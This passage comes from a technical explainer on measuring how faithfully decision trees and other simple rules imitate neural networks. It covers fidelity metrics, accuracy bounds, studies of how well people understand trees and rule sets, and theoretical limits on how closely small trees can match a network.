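| F1 score for "yes" | 0 | 0.53 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.50 |

Per-class agreement is fidelity measured separately on the inputs that the network accepts and on those that it rejects. For the second tree these are 40/50 = 80% and 890/950 = 94%, and the average is 87%. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes this approach for data in which one class is rare. The average is ordinary fidelity on a different input distribution, with half of the inputs drawn from those that the network accepts and half from those that it rejects, so the criterion needs no other change.

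The F1 score is the harmonic mean of two proportions, an average that stays close to the smaller one. The second tree answers "yes" on 100 inputs and the network on 50, with 40 in common, so the proportions are 40/100 = 0.4 and 40/50 = 0.8. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* uses F1 to measure fidelity in its study of diabetes risk, where only 11.8% of patients have the disease.

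Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance. *Model family selection for classification using Neural Decision Trees* (2020) uses it to compare a decision tree with a neural network built from that tree:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement we would expect if each model kept its share of "yes" answers but gave them to inputs at random. For the second tree, *p*ₑ = 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.86, so *κ* = (0.93 − 0.86)/(1 − 0.86) = 0.5. For the leaf, *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 0.95, so *κ* = 0. *Towards Practical and Usable In-network Classification* (2025), which compares classifiers running on network hardware with the same models on a server, prefers kappa to simple agreement for this reason.

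These measures can mislead too. The second tree scores 87%, but the network gives a different answer on 60% of the inputs for which the tree answers "yes". It is safer to report plain fidelity, the fidelity of the best single leaf, and the agreement for each class.

For probabilities, the natural baseline is a model that always predicts the same number. Burger calculates a skill score by dividing the model's squared difference from the network by the baseline's, then subtracting the result from 1. A perfect match scores 1, a model that only equals the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. In the experiment with the crescents, average skill was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.258 close to the point being explained.

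The *R*² statistic works the same way, with the average of the network's outputs as its baseline. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) used it to score local explanations of a network on eight datasets. Decision trees matched the network better than linear models on six of them, but neither class was reliably faithful. Trees scored 0.890 and linear models 0.297 on California house prices, while on a diabetes dataset trees scored 0.562 and linear models 0.886.

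*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) looks for simple rules that describe large networks trained to make predictions from tables of data, and requires each rule to pass several tests. A rule must correlate with the network's probabilities at 0.85 or more, come within 3 percentage points of its accuracy and reach a kappa of at least 0.8. It must also keep matching the network after the researchers disable the parts that are irrelevant under the rule. In tasks with ten classes, one rule passed this last test but failed the first, with a correlation of 0.71 to 0.76.

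### What fidelity implies about accuracy

As in the repayment example, a tree's accuracy can differ from the network's by at most the probability that the two disagree. In symbols, let *a* be the probability that only the tree is right, and *b* the probability that only the network is right. Then

accuracy(*g*) − accuracy(*f*) = *a* − *b*

Since *a* + *b* is at most 1 − fidelity(*g*), it follows that

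|accuracy(*g*) − accuracy(*f*)| ≤ 1 − fidelity(*g*)

A tree that is 92% faithful to a 90% accurate network is between 82% and 98% accurate. Its accuracy is 98% if the tree is right whenever the two disagree, and 82% if the network is. These bounds apply only when we measure fidelity and accuracy on the same input distribution, so high fidelity on artificial inputs guarantees nothing about accuracy on real ones.

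When there are only two labels, one of the models must be right whenever they disagree. In that case *a* + *b* equals the disagreement exactly, and we can calculate *a* and *b* from published figures. Craven and Shavlik's results for TREPAN give the following percentages:

| Problem | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Only network right | Only tree right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 4.30 | 1.60 |
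| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 8.65 | 5.65 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 5.15 | 2.45 |
| Congressional voting | 92.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 2.75 | 1.35 |

In all four problems, the tree corrected some of the network's mistakes but made a larger number of new ones. Fidelity can be low even when the two models have similar accuracy. On the promoter problem, their accuracies differ by only 3 points, yet they disagree on 14.3% of sequences.

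Two models can also agree because both are usually right. If each is 90% accurate, both are right on at least 80% of inputs, even if they are unrelated. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* proposes checking for this by training a second network independently, extracting a simple model from it by the same procedure, and measuring how well that model matches the first network. If it matches about as well as the model extracted from the first network, the agreement comes from shared accuracy rather than imitation.

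### When fidelity and accuracy conflict

Researchers in the 1990s generally wanted extracted rules to be both faithful and accurate. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction: Using Neural Networks or for Neural Networks?*, argued that this is sometimes impossible. Suppose we can adjust the rules to cover a new test case that the network mislabels. Copying the network's label lowers their accuracy, while giving the true label lowers their fidelity. Zhou had met this problem with an earlier algorithm. One configuration gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy, another gave the reverse, and there was no agreed way to choose between them.

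Zhou's solution was to separate two goals. Someone who wants an accurate and readable predictor is extracting rules *using* a network and should ignore fidelity, because the network is only a tool. Extracting rules *for* a network is meant to help people understand it, so they should ignore accuracy. Rules that are more accurate than the network are even undesirable in this case, because they differ from the network's behavior.

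The network's error rate, *e*, limits how severe this conflict can be. By the same reasoning as for the accuracy bound, scoring a tree against the network's labels instead of the true ones changes its score by at most *e*. The most faithful tree in a class can therefore be at most 2*e* less accurate than the most accurate one. This limit is 2 percentage points for a network that is 99% accurate, so the choice of goal hardly matters, but it is 50 points for a network that is 75% accurate.

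Evidence on whether closer imitation improves accuracy comes mainly from distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a strong positive correlation between fidelity and performance gains when training data were scarce. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025), which studied language models, found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation.

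Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested whether faithful explanations capture what makes a network better than simpler models. The experiments compare three models that predict numbers instead of labels: a linear model trained on the real outcomes, a neural network, and a linear "surrogate" trained to imitate the network. Fidelity is the *R*² between the surrogate's predictions and the network's. On data about medical insurance costs, the surrogate's fidelity was 0.92, but its *R*² against the real costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for the linear model trained on real costs. The surrogate therefore kept none of the network's advantage over that linear model.

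The surrogate had little chance of beating the ordinary linear model, because both are linear and the ordinary one is the best linear fit to the outcomes in its training data. Its shortfall of 0.11 is more surprising. A fidelity of 0.92 on this scale is a weaker guarantee than 92% agreement on labels. The network's typical error is √(1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.36 standard deviations of the real costs. If the network's predictions vary about as much as the costs do, the surrogate typically differs from the network by √(1 − 0.92) ≈ 0.28 in the same units. In the worst case the two add up to 0.64, which gives an *R*² of 1 − 0.64² ≈ 0.59. The surrogate's actual *R*² of 0.67 is above that minimum.

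Eshbaugh's experiment on California house prices shows that a surrogate can also be more accurate than its network outside the training range. The models learned from areas in the middle 80% of incomes, where the surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 and its typical error was 0.199 higher than the network's. In the richest tenth, the network predicted prices less accurately than it had in the middle range. Fidelity there was again about 0.65, but the surrogate's error was 0.086 lower than the network's. In the poorest tenth, fidelity fell to 0.289.

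These results are a reason not to use a faithful surrogate as a predictor, or as an explanation of what drives house prices or medical costs. They aren't evidence against fidelity as a measure of how well a tree describes a network, and Eshbaugh accepts that fidelity is informative about the model's behaviour. If a bank uses a network to decide on loans, applicants receive the network's decisions, including its mistakes, so an auditor who wants to know whom the bank turns away needs a tree that reproduces those mistakes.

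## Which classes of rules people can understand

A faithful tree helps the auditor only if the auditor can follow it. The criterion measures only faithfulness, so whoever chooses the class has to decide which trees people can understand. Someone who sets a limit of five nodes is assuming that people can understand any tree within that limit. Lage, Chen and colleagues point out in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) that it is hard to imagine anyone finding a tree with 5,000 nodes as interpretable as one with five, but that it is less clear whether to aim for fewer nodes or for shorter paths.

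### Counting nodes, paths and features

In a binary tree, limits on nodes, leaves and splits are equivalent, since each number determines the other two. A depth limit instead caps the number of splits on the longest path, and so the number of tests behind any single decision. The tree can still be large, because a tree of depth *k* can have 2ᵏ leaves. A limit on distinct features caps how many facts the reader needs about a case. We can also average the number of tests over the input distribution, which measures the work of classifying a typical case.

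Here are these measures for four trees that describe the majority network, with all eight combinations of answers equally likely:

| Tree | Nodes | Depth | Distinct features | Average tests | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings only | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6/8 |
| Savings and a home | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 6/8 |
| Savings, and also a home or a clean record | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1.75 | 7/8 |
| Exact match | 11 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 8/8 |

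A depth limit of three or a feature limit of three allows the exact tree, but a seven-node limit excludes it. A depth limit of two excludes both the exact tree and the seven-node tree, and no tree that shallow has a fidelity above 6/8.

The right measure depends on what the reader does with the tree. A loan officer who looks up one applicant at a time follows a single path and may not care how many others there are. An auditor who wants to know the bank's whole policy has to read every path, so the number of nodes matters more.

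### What a split may test

A tree's node count ignores how complicated each split's test is. If a split may test any function of the input, a three-node tree can test whether the network approves the applicant and label its leaves "approve" and "reject". This tree has 100% fidelity under every input distribution but explains nothing about the network's decision. A size limit therefore does little to keep trees understandable unless we also fix the vocabulary, the list of tests that splits may use.

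Less contrived tests cause a similar problem. The loan network from the first section is a single unit, so a tree can reproduce it with one split that tests whether the weighted sum of the inputs is above zero. This tree also has three nodes, but readers have to calculate the sum themselves. Lage and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people preferred trees whose splits don't combine features in this way.

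A milder extension allows tests of the form "at least *m* of these *n* conditions hold". With such tests, a five-node tree can match the loan network on all 32 inputs instead of 28. The tree first tests for a steady income, then for at least two of savings, a home and a clean record. Most people can follow a test that only requires counting to two, so this seems a reasonable addition.

The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. Suppose a network approves anyone who answers "yes" to at least five of nine questions. A tree with one counting test reproduces it in three nodes. If each split tests one answer, a path can end only after five yeses or five noes. There are 126 paths of each kind, so the tree needs 252 leaves and 503 nodes. *Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) uses majority functions like this one to show that a classifier can need a deep tree even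 though every decision has a short justification. Here any five matching answers determine the decision, but the tree has a depth of nine.

One remedy is to count symbols instead of nodes. A test for at least two of savings, a home and a clean record then uses four symbols: three features and a number. Two leaf labels bring the total for the majority network to six, compared with eleven for the exact tree that tests one feature at a time. The test of the network's own output would need as many symbols as writing out the network, so it would no longer fit within a small size limit. The count must also include definitions, because otherwise someone could define "creditworthy" as "approved by the network" and use the word as a single symbol.

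### Trees, rule lists, rule sets and scores

A rule list is a sequence of rules in which each applies only if none of the earlier ones did. Any tree with five nodes is also a rule list, because its top split has a leaf on one side. An example is "if there is no steady income, reject; otherwise, if there are savings, approve; otherwise, reject." Longer lists are harder to read out of order, since the tenth rule applies only if the first nine did not.

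The rules in a rule set have no order, so people can read each one separately. The set then needs a way to handle cases that match conflicting rules or no rule at all. A sparse linear model gives points for a few features and compares the total with a threshold. The majority network takes a different form in each class:

| Class | Description of the majority network |
|---|---|
| Tree | Eleven nodes, with one feature per split |
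| Rule list | If savings and a home, approve; otherwise, if neither, reject; otherwise, if a clean record, approve; otherwise, reject |
| Rule set | Approve if savings and a home, if savings and a clean record, or if a home and a clean record; reject everyone else |
| Linear model | One point each for savings, a home and a clean record; approve at two points |

The linear model is the shortest here because the three answers are interchangeable. It can't describe a network that approves when exactly one of two answers is yes, but a seven-node tree can match that network perfectly.

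Cooper and colleagues count a classifier as interpretable if, for every input, the values of at most *k* features are enough to guarantee the label. Every decision tree of depth *k* qualifies, because each path tests at most *k* features and those tests determine the label. Linear models, rule lists and neural networks may need a number of features proportional to the total.

They also prove that any qualifying classifier with yes/no features has an equivalent rule set with at most *k*ᵏ rules, each with at most *k* conditions. This bound is 4 rules for *k* = 2, 27 for *k* = 3 and 3,125 for *k* = 5, and some classifiers need that many. Short justifications for individual decisions therefore guarantee a short overall description only when *k* is very small.

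Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, instead ask how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a model. They compare linear models and neural networks with a class of decision diagrams that includes trees. "Easy" in this table means that the computing time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model, and "hard" means that no such method exists under standard assumptions:

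| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to this input that would change its label? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of this input's features that guarantees its label? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| If we know only some features, how many of the possible inputs get a "yes"? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

Neural networks do worst overall, which fits the common view that they are hard to interpret. Neither of the other two classes beats the other on every question. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that this is the right notion of interpretability. It can't help us choose a size limit, because it describes how computing time grows as models become large, and all three questions are easy for a tree with five nodes.

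### Experiments with readers

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, tested how well people could use decision tables, binary trees, if-then rules and "oblique" rules, which combine several features in one condition. A decision table lists combinations of answers and gives a label for each. Participants used each format to solve problems, such as classifying a case or deciding whether two models were equivalent. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with the tables, and voted them the easiest to use.

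This is evidence against assuming that trees are the most readable class. However, *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) notes that the participants were all business students with no experience of any of the formats. Other comparisons have favoured different formats. Lage and colleagues cite one in which people preferred trees to tables, and another in which they described parts of a model faster and more accurately with rule sets than with rule lists.

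Piltaver and colleagues studied differences among trees. Their survey had 98 questions about trees that classify animals, each with 3 to 11 leaves. The 69 respondents were researchers, university staff and students in computing, and 52 completed every task. Respondents classified animals, worked out what would change a classification, checked statements against a tree, and looked for unusual cases such as flightless birds. They also rated how hard 11 of the trees were to understand.

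The average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, 0.88 with the number of nodes and 0.57 with depth. The correlations for leaves and nodes differ only because some trees had splits with three or four branches; in binary trees they would be identical. For small trees and technically trained readers, the size limit used here is therefore a good guide to how difficult a tree seems.

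A decision tree that is easy to apply to a single case may still be hard to learn from. When respondents used trees to classify animals, they gave the right answer 97.6% of the time. Finding unusual cases was much harder, with 72.8% correct overall, 89% among data-mining experts and 64% among students. The time respondents took depended most on how far down the tree they had to read to answer the question. When they classified animals, reading further significantly increased the time in 13 of 18 comparisons and the perceived difficulty in 16.

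Presentation also affected how easy a tree was to understand. Respondents compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant that one was much easier to understand. They preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by an average of 1.92. The preference for a diagram over plain text was larger, at 2.31, and that for meaningful names over meaningless ones was 1.54.

Lage and colleagues measured how much time different kinds of complexity cost readers of rule sets. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the 367 who passed a practice test and didn't pause for too long. Participants read rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that prior knowledge could not help them. They then predicted a recommendation, checked one, or decided whether changing one fact would make a difference. The researchers varied the number of rules, their length,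 how often conditions recurred, and the number of newly defined concepts. They estimated these effects on the time taken to answer correctly:

| Change | Extra seconds, medical version | Extra seconds, food version |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each line's output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more defined concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |

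The effect of repetition could be due to chance. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed.

Defined concepts slowed people down the most, which supports counting definitions when we measure size. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept in full instead of naming it. But participants needed every concept to reach the answer, whereas they could skip lines that didn't apply. Part of the difference between concepts and lines may therefore reflect the number of steps they had to take, which also slowed Piltaver's respondents.

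These experiments test whether people can work with a set of rules. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) also tested whether understanding a model helps people use it well. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. All participants saw the same apartments and predictions.

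In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst, worse even than people who saw no weights. Showing people a model's workings can therefore make its behaviour harder to anticipate if there is too much to take in. This supports a strict size limit, although eight weights in a linear model may not be comparable to eight splits in a tree.

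Being able to predict the model didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on it. On ordinary apartments, participants followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, although copying it would have improved their estimates. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's price was far too high, and people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The difference almost disappeared in the fourth experiment when a message pointed out the unusual layout, which suggests the weights had distracted people from it.

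An extracted tree is meant to show what the network does, so people's ability to predict the model is the more relevant result for extraction. An auditor who also wants to find the network's mistakes can't assume a readable tree will reveal them.

### Whether size is too simple a measure

Alex Freitas argued in a 2014 position paper on comprehensible classifiers that size is too simple a measure of comprehensibility, because it counts the parts of a model without accounting for what they mean to the reader. A loan applicant could make sense of a five-node tree that tests for savings and a home, but not of a tree the same size that tests whether two unexplained codes exceed 0.37.

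Piltaver's survey supports this objection, since replacing meaningful names with meaningless ones made a tree harder to understand without changing its size. On some questions, negation had a larger effect than adding leaves or having to read further down the tree. This suggests that "has a clean record" may be easier to work with than "has not missed a payment", though the two tests are identical.

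A small tree can also leave out too much. Lage and colleagues cite a study in which people needed fairly complete explanations to understand accurately how a recommendation system worked. The three-node tree for the majority network is easy to read, but someone who learned only that tree would be wrong about a quarter of applicants.

An explicit limit can be tested and revised, whereas an expert's impression that a model "looks interpretable" is harder to check. For example, Lage's experiments suggest that designers of rule sets should worry more about length and new concepts than about repeating conditions across rules, which they had tried to avoid. Similarly, a bank could give its loan officers trees of five, seven and eleven nodes and measure how well the officers predict the network's decisions.

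More elaborate measures don't necessarily work better. Piltaver and colleagues propose one that adds up the number of branches at each split on a case's path to its leaf, then averages these totals over all cases. In a binary tree, this is exactly twice the average number of tests. The measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the difficulty ratings, slightly below the 0.97 for counting leaves. With only 11 trees, this difference is too small to show which measure is better, but there is no reason here to abandon the simpler one.

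This reply doesn't answer the part of the objection about meaning, because counting nodes doesn't show whether a particular reader understands a feature. Before the search begins, whoever sets the limit therefore also has to restrict the vocabulary to features the intended readers know.

### Limiting features instead of nodes

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, limit the number of features instead of the number of nodes. They cite psychological research finding that people can handle only about four or five interacting variables at once. Their method returns a set of features rather than a tree. The set, *K*, contains at most *k* features that together do the most to determine the network's label.

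To score a set, we draw an input *x* from the input distribution and then a second input *z* that matches *x* on the features in *K* but is otherwise random. The relevance of *K* is the probability that the network gives both inputs the same label:

relevance(*K*) = Pr[*f*(*x*) = *f*(*z*)]

Fidelity requires a rule that predicts the label. The most faithful rule that uses only the features in *K* gives each combination of their values the label that the network gives most often. If the network approves a share *p* of the inputs with some combination, this rule is right about the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. Relevance instead counts *p*² + (1 − *p*)², the chance that two such inputs get the same label. The two measures differ for the majority network:

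| Features in *K* | Relevance | Best fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Savings | 62.5% | 75% |
| Savings and home | 75% | 75% |
| Savings, home and payment record | 100% | 100% |

Adding home ownership to savings increases relevance but not fidelity. If we know both, we can be certain about the half of applicants who have both or neither, but can only guess about the rest. If we know only savings, we are right about three quarters of applicants with savings and three quarters of those without. The number of errors is the same, but relevance is higher when we are certain about some applicants and guessing about others than when we are three-quarters sure about everyone.

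So the most relevant set isn't always the one with the most faithful rule. Suppose that a network approves half of all applicants. Feature A divides the applicants into two equal groups with approval rates of 75% and 25%, so the best rule based on it has a fidelity of 75%, and its relevance is 62.5%. Feature B picks out 24% of applicants, all of whom the network rejects. The best rule based on it has a lower fidelity, 74%, but the feature has a higher relevance, about 66%.

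However, the measures can't be too far apart. If the best rule is wrong about a share *m* of the inputs with some combination of values, two random inputs with that combination get different labels with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*), which is between *m* and 2*m* because *m* is at most 1/2. The same bounds hold on average over all combinations, so one minus the relevance of a set is between one and two times the disagreement of its best rule, and a set with high relevance always has a faithful rule.

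That rule may still be long. Five yes/no features have 32 combinations, so the rule can require a decision table with 32 entries or a tree with 63 nodes. A five-node tree uses at most two features, so a limit of five features is much looser than a limit of five nodes. An auditor can learn from a five-feature rule which facts matter most, but not how the network combines them.

Koriche and Bounia's algorithm needs only queries to the network. It works for networks with two labels and assumes that the features are independent, with a limited number of possible values each. Under these conditions, we can write the network's label, coded as +1 or −1, as a weighted sum of terms that each depend on one group of features. This is a form of Fourier analysis. The squares of the weights add up to 1, and

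relevance(*K*) = (1 + *W*)/2

where *W* is the sum of the squared weights for groups that lie entirely within *K*. The majority network has four such terms, one for each feature and one for all three together, and each has a squared weight of 1/4. The set of savings and home contains two of these groups, so *W* = 1/2 and the relevance is 75%, as in the table.

The algorithm uses queries to find the terms with large weights. It then discards features that contribute little to them and compares every set of at most *k* remaining features. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the relevance of the set it returns is within *ε* of the highest possible for that size. The running time is polynomial in the total number of features and in (*ck*/*ε*)ᵏ, where *c* is the largest number of values a feature can take, so the algorithm is practical only for small *k*.

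The guarantee also limits how often the best rule using the algorithm's set of features disagrees with the network. If some rule with *k* features disagrees with the network on 5% of inputs, the set containing those features has a relevance of at least 90%. The algorithm's set then has a relevance of at least 90% − *ε*, so the best rule using that set disagrees with the network on at most 10% + *ε* of inputs.

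Koriche and Bounia tested the algorithm on small neural networks trained on nine datasets with 8 to 20 yes/no features. It found the most relevant set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for a simpler method that adds one feature at a time and can miss features that matter only in combination. The simpler method finished in a fraction of a second, while the new algorithm took 4 to 41 minutes to choose five features.

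The method performed much better than guaranteed. The experiments used *ε* = 0.35, a weak guarantee because even an empty set has a relevance of at least 50%. They also used a hundredth of the samples the proof requires, yet the largest shortfall in relevance was 0.004.

For a network trained on credit data, the best three features were having no checking account, a loan longer than 18 months, and savings below 100. Their relevance was 75.3%, so the best rule that uses them agrees with the network on between 75% and 88% of inputs.

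Those figures apply to artificial applicants whose features are independent, as the method assumes. This assumption can affect which features the method selects. For a network trained on data about criminal defendants, the best set of three features contained the number of prior offences, whether the person was over 31, and whether they were under 25. Because the method treats features as independent, its inputs include impossible people who are both over 31 and under 25.

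## How closely a small tree can match a network

The approximation gap is how often the best tree within the size limit disagrees with the network. Unlimited queries and a perfect search would not reduce it. For a network with two labels, the gap is at most one half, because a single leaf with the network's more common label agrees with the network at least half the time. The gap is close to one half for some networks and close to zero for others.

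### Parity and sloping boundaries

Parity is the worst case for a small tree. A parity network outputs 1 if an odd number of its binary inputs are 1. Suppose the inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the path to a leaf leaves an input untested, flipping that input changes the network's output but not the tree's, so the leaf matches the network in exactly half of the cases that reach it. A five-node tree tests at most two inputs on any path, so with three or more inputs every five-node tree has a fidelity of exactly 50%.

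Only a leaf whose path tests all *n* inputs can do better, because just one combination of inputs reaches it. A tree with *m* such leaves has a fidelity of at most

1/2 + *m*/2ⁿ⁺¹

With ten inputs, a fidelity of 75% takes 512 of these leaves. An exact match takes 1,024 leaves, or 2,047 nodes in total, while a network needs only ten hidden units for the same task. The first unit switches on if at least one input is 1, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output unit adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones, which gives 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even count.

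This result depends on the input distribution and on the tests that splits may use. If each of three inputs is independently 1 only 10% of the time, the number of 1s is even in 75.6% of cases, so a single leaf that always predicts "even" has 75.6% fidelity. A tree that could split on whether the number of 1s is odd would match the network exactly with three nodes.

Few real tasks look like parity, but many networks have sloping boundaries, which cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose that a network receives an applicant's income and savings, both scaled from 0 to 1, and approves if their sum is above 1. On a plot of the two numbers, the boundary is a diagonal line. Each split compares one number with a threshold, so each leaf covers a rectangle. If the line crosses a leaf over a horizontal distance *l*, the rectangle contains a square with sides of length *l* that the line cuts in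 half. The leaf therefore gets an area of at least *l*²/2 wrong. The distances add up to 1, and the total error is smallest when they are equal. With applicants spread evenly over the plot, the best tree with *L* leaves follows the line like a staircase and has a fidelity of

1 − 1/(2*L*)

| Nodes | Best fidelity, parity of three inputs | Best fidelity, sum of two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
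| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 50% | 83.3% |
| 7 | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| 9 | 75% | 90% |
| 15 | 100% | 93.75% |
| 99 | 100% | 99% |

For the sum, the first two splits remove two thirds of the disagreement between the tree and the network, and each further halving of the disagreement requires twice as many leaves. For parity, the first two splits do not reduce the disagreement.

A different set of applicants can make the sum as hard for a small tree to match as parity. Suppose 100 pairs of applicants sit at equal intervals along the line, with one member of each pair just above it and the other just below. In any rectangle, the numbers of applicants from the two sides then differ by at most one, so a tree with three leaves can label at most 101 of the 200 correctly. These borderline applicants may be the ones an auditor most wants to understand.

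### Three possible cases

*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) studies which networks small trees can match under every input distribution. The trees split on tests from a base class, such as thresholds on single features, and a tree's complexity is its depth. A network is "approximable" if, for every input distribution and every *ε* above zero, some finite tree, however deep, disagrees with it on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs. It is "uniformly interpretable" if a single function of *ε* bounds the necessary depth under every distribution. "Interpretable" is slightly weaker, because the bound has to hold only when *ε* is below some threshold, which may depend on the distribution.

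We might expect a whole range of behaviour between these definitions, with the depth growing slowly for some networks and quickly for others as *ε* shrinks. Bressan and colleagues prove that there are only three cases if the base class has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the tests can divide into two groups in every possible way, and it is finite for most simple tests, including thresholds and straight lines. The cases are:

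1. Under some distribution, a certain amount of disagreement remains however deep the tree is.
2. Trees can match the network as closely as we like, but no function of *ε* limits their depth under every distribution.
3. One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every *ε*.

The main example is a ball, which is a disc in two dimensions. Suppose a network outputs "yes" for points within distance 1 of the centre and "no" for all others.

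If splits can test only a point's horizontal position, the network falls under the first case. The centre of the disc and a point two units directly above it have the same horizontal position, so every tree gives them the same label. If these two points are the only inputs and are equally likely, every tree is wrong half the time.

If splits can use any straight line, trees can match the disc as closely as we like. For example, we can collect many labeled points and give every new point the label of its nearest neighbour. This divides the plane into regions with straight edges, which a tree can reproduce. But we need more regions as the inputs crowd closer to the circle, so no single depth is enough, and the disc is an example of the second case.

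The third case arises if there is a margin, a ring just outside the disc that contains no inputs. A polygon that fits inside the ring then separates the two labels perfectly, however the inputs are distributed elsewhere. A tree can test the sides of the polygon one after another, with one split per side. In two dimensions, the smallest suitable polygons and the trees that test them this way have the following sizes:

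| Width of the empty ring | Sides | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 47 |
| 0.001 | 71 | 143 |

The network that adds income and savings belongs to the second case if each split tests only one number. By moving the pairs of applicants closer together and adding more pairs, we can limit any tree of fixed size to a fidelity just above 50%. So there may be no limit to the depth a tree needs to match even a network with one unit and two weights. The network would move to the third case if there were a margin around the line or if a split could test the sum.

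### Why nothing lies between the cases

The proof depends on whether trees of some fixed depth *d* can match the network slightly better than guessing under every distribution of inputs. We use a fidelity of 60%, but any figure between 50% and 100% would work.

Suppose first that no depth is enough. Then for every depth there is a bad distribution under which trees of that depth agree with the network on less than 60% of inputs. For any proposed limit on depth as a function of *ε*, we can build a single distribution for which the limit fails. It draws from one bad distribution half the time, from a second a quarter of the time, from a third an eighth of the time, and so on. Since the *n*th bad distribution supplies 1/2ⁿ of all inputs, a tree that disagrees with the network on at most 0.4/2ⁿ of all inputs can disagree on at most 40% of those from the *n*th. We choose the *n*th bad distribution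 so that matching the network this closely requires a deeper tree than the proposed limit allows.

Suppose that some depth *d* is enough. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, a result from game theory, then implies that for any finite set of inputs, we can draw trees of depth *d* at random so that each input gets the right label with probability at least 60%. If we draw enough trees, a majority vote among them labels every input in the set correctly. The number of trees, *k*, depends on the 60% figure and the VC dimension, but not on the number of inputs.

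A single tree can reproduce this vote. We replace every leaf of the first tree with a copy of the second tree, every leaf of the result with a copy of the third, and so on. Each final leaf gets the majority label of the trees along its path. The combined tree is at most *kd* deep. A large enough set of inputs represents the whole distribution to within *ε*, so the combined tree disagrees with the network on at most *ε* of all inputs. A smaller *ε* requires a larger set of inputs but not a deeper tree.

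The fixed depth may be far too large for a reader. If 100 trees of depth two take part in the vote, the combined tree can have a depth of 200. Bressan and colleagues also prove a version that needs no assumption about the VC dimension. If trees of depth *d* always reach a fidelity of at least 1/2 + *γ*, then a disagreement of *ε* takes a depth of at most

(*d*/2*γ*²) log(1/2*ε*)

With *d* = 2, *γ* = 0.1 and *ε* = 0.05, this limit is above 200 too.

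The theorem is even less informative about readability when the features are yes/no. A tree can always test all *n* features, so every such network belongs to the third case, with a depth of at most *n*. Parity of ten inputs has a fixed depth of ten, but its tree has 2,047 nodes. The theorem is more useful for numerical features, where it separates networks that need deeper trees from those that need different splits. If the necessary depth keeps growing as inputs move closer to the boundary, any fixed size budget will eventually be too small.

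Even though the depth is fixed, the best tree can change with the distribution and with *ε*. Bressan and colleagues prove that suitable trees exist, but they don't address how many inputs or how much computing time it takes to find one.

### Measured fits

Researchers usually study the approximation gap for a trained network by fitting trees and measuring how closely they match it. A good fit proves that the gap is small, but a poor fit may only mean that the search missed a better tree. Ruling that out can be very hard. Vidal and Ferry cite a proof that even deciding whether a given tree is equivalent to a collection of trees is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in all cases.

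Linear models are easier, since a standard calculation finds the best linear fit to a set of predictions. Eshbaugh therefore treats the *R*² of this fit as a property of the network, its "linearity score".

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos trained networks with increasing numbers of hidden layers on the same data and explained individual predictions with simple models fitted to nearby inputs. With three or more hidden layers, the *R*² of the linear models often fell below 0.2. Decision trees did somewhat better at first, but their fit levelled off or fell after two or three layers. With four layers, the trees' fit was lowest on a wine dataset, at 0.395.

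Neural decision trees, which replace each yes/no split with a gradual transition, kept a much better fit as the networks grew. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that readers can still trace a path through such a tree. However, every leaf contributes to the output, so no single path fully determines it.

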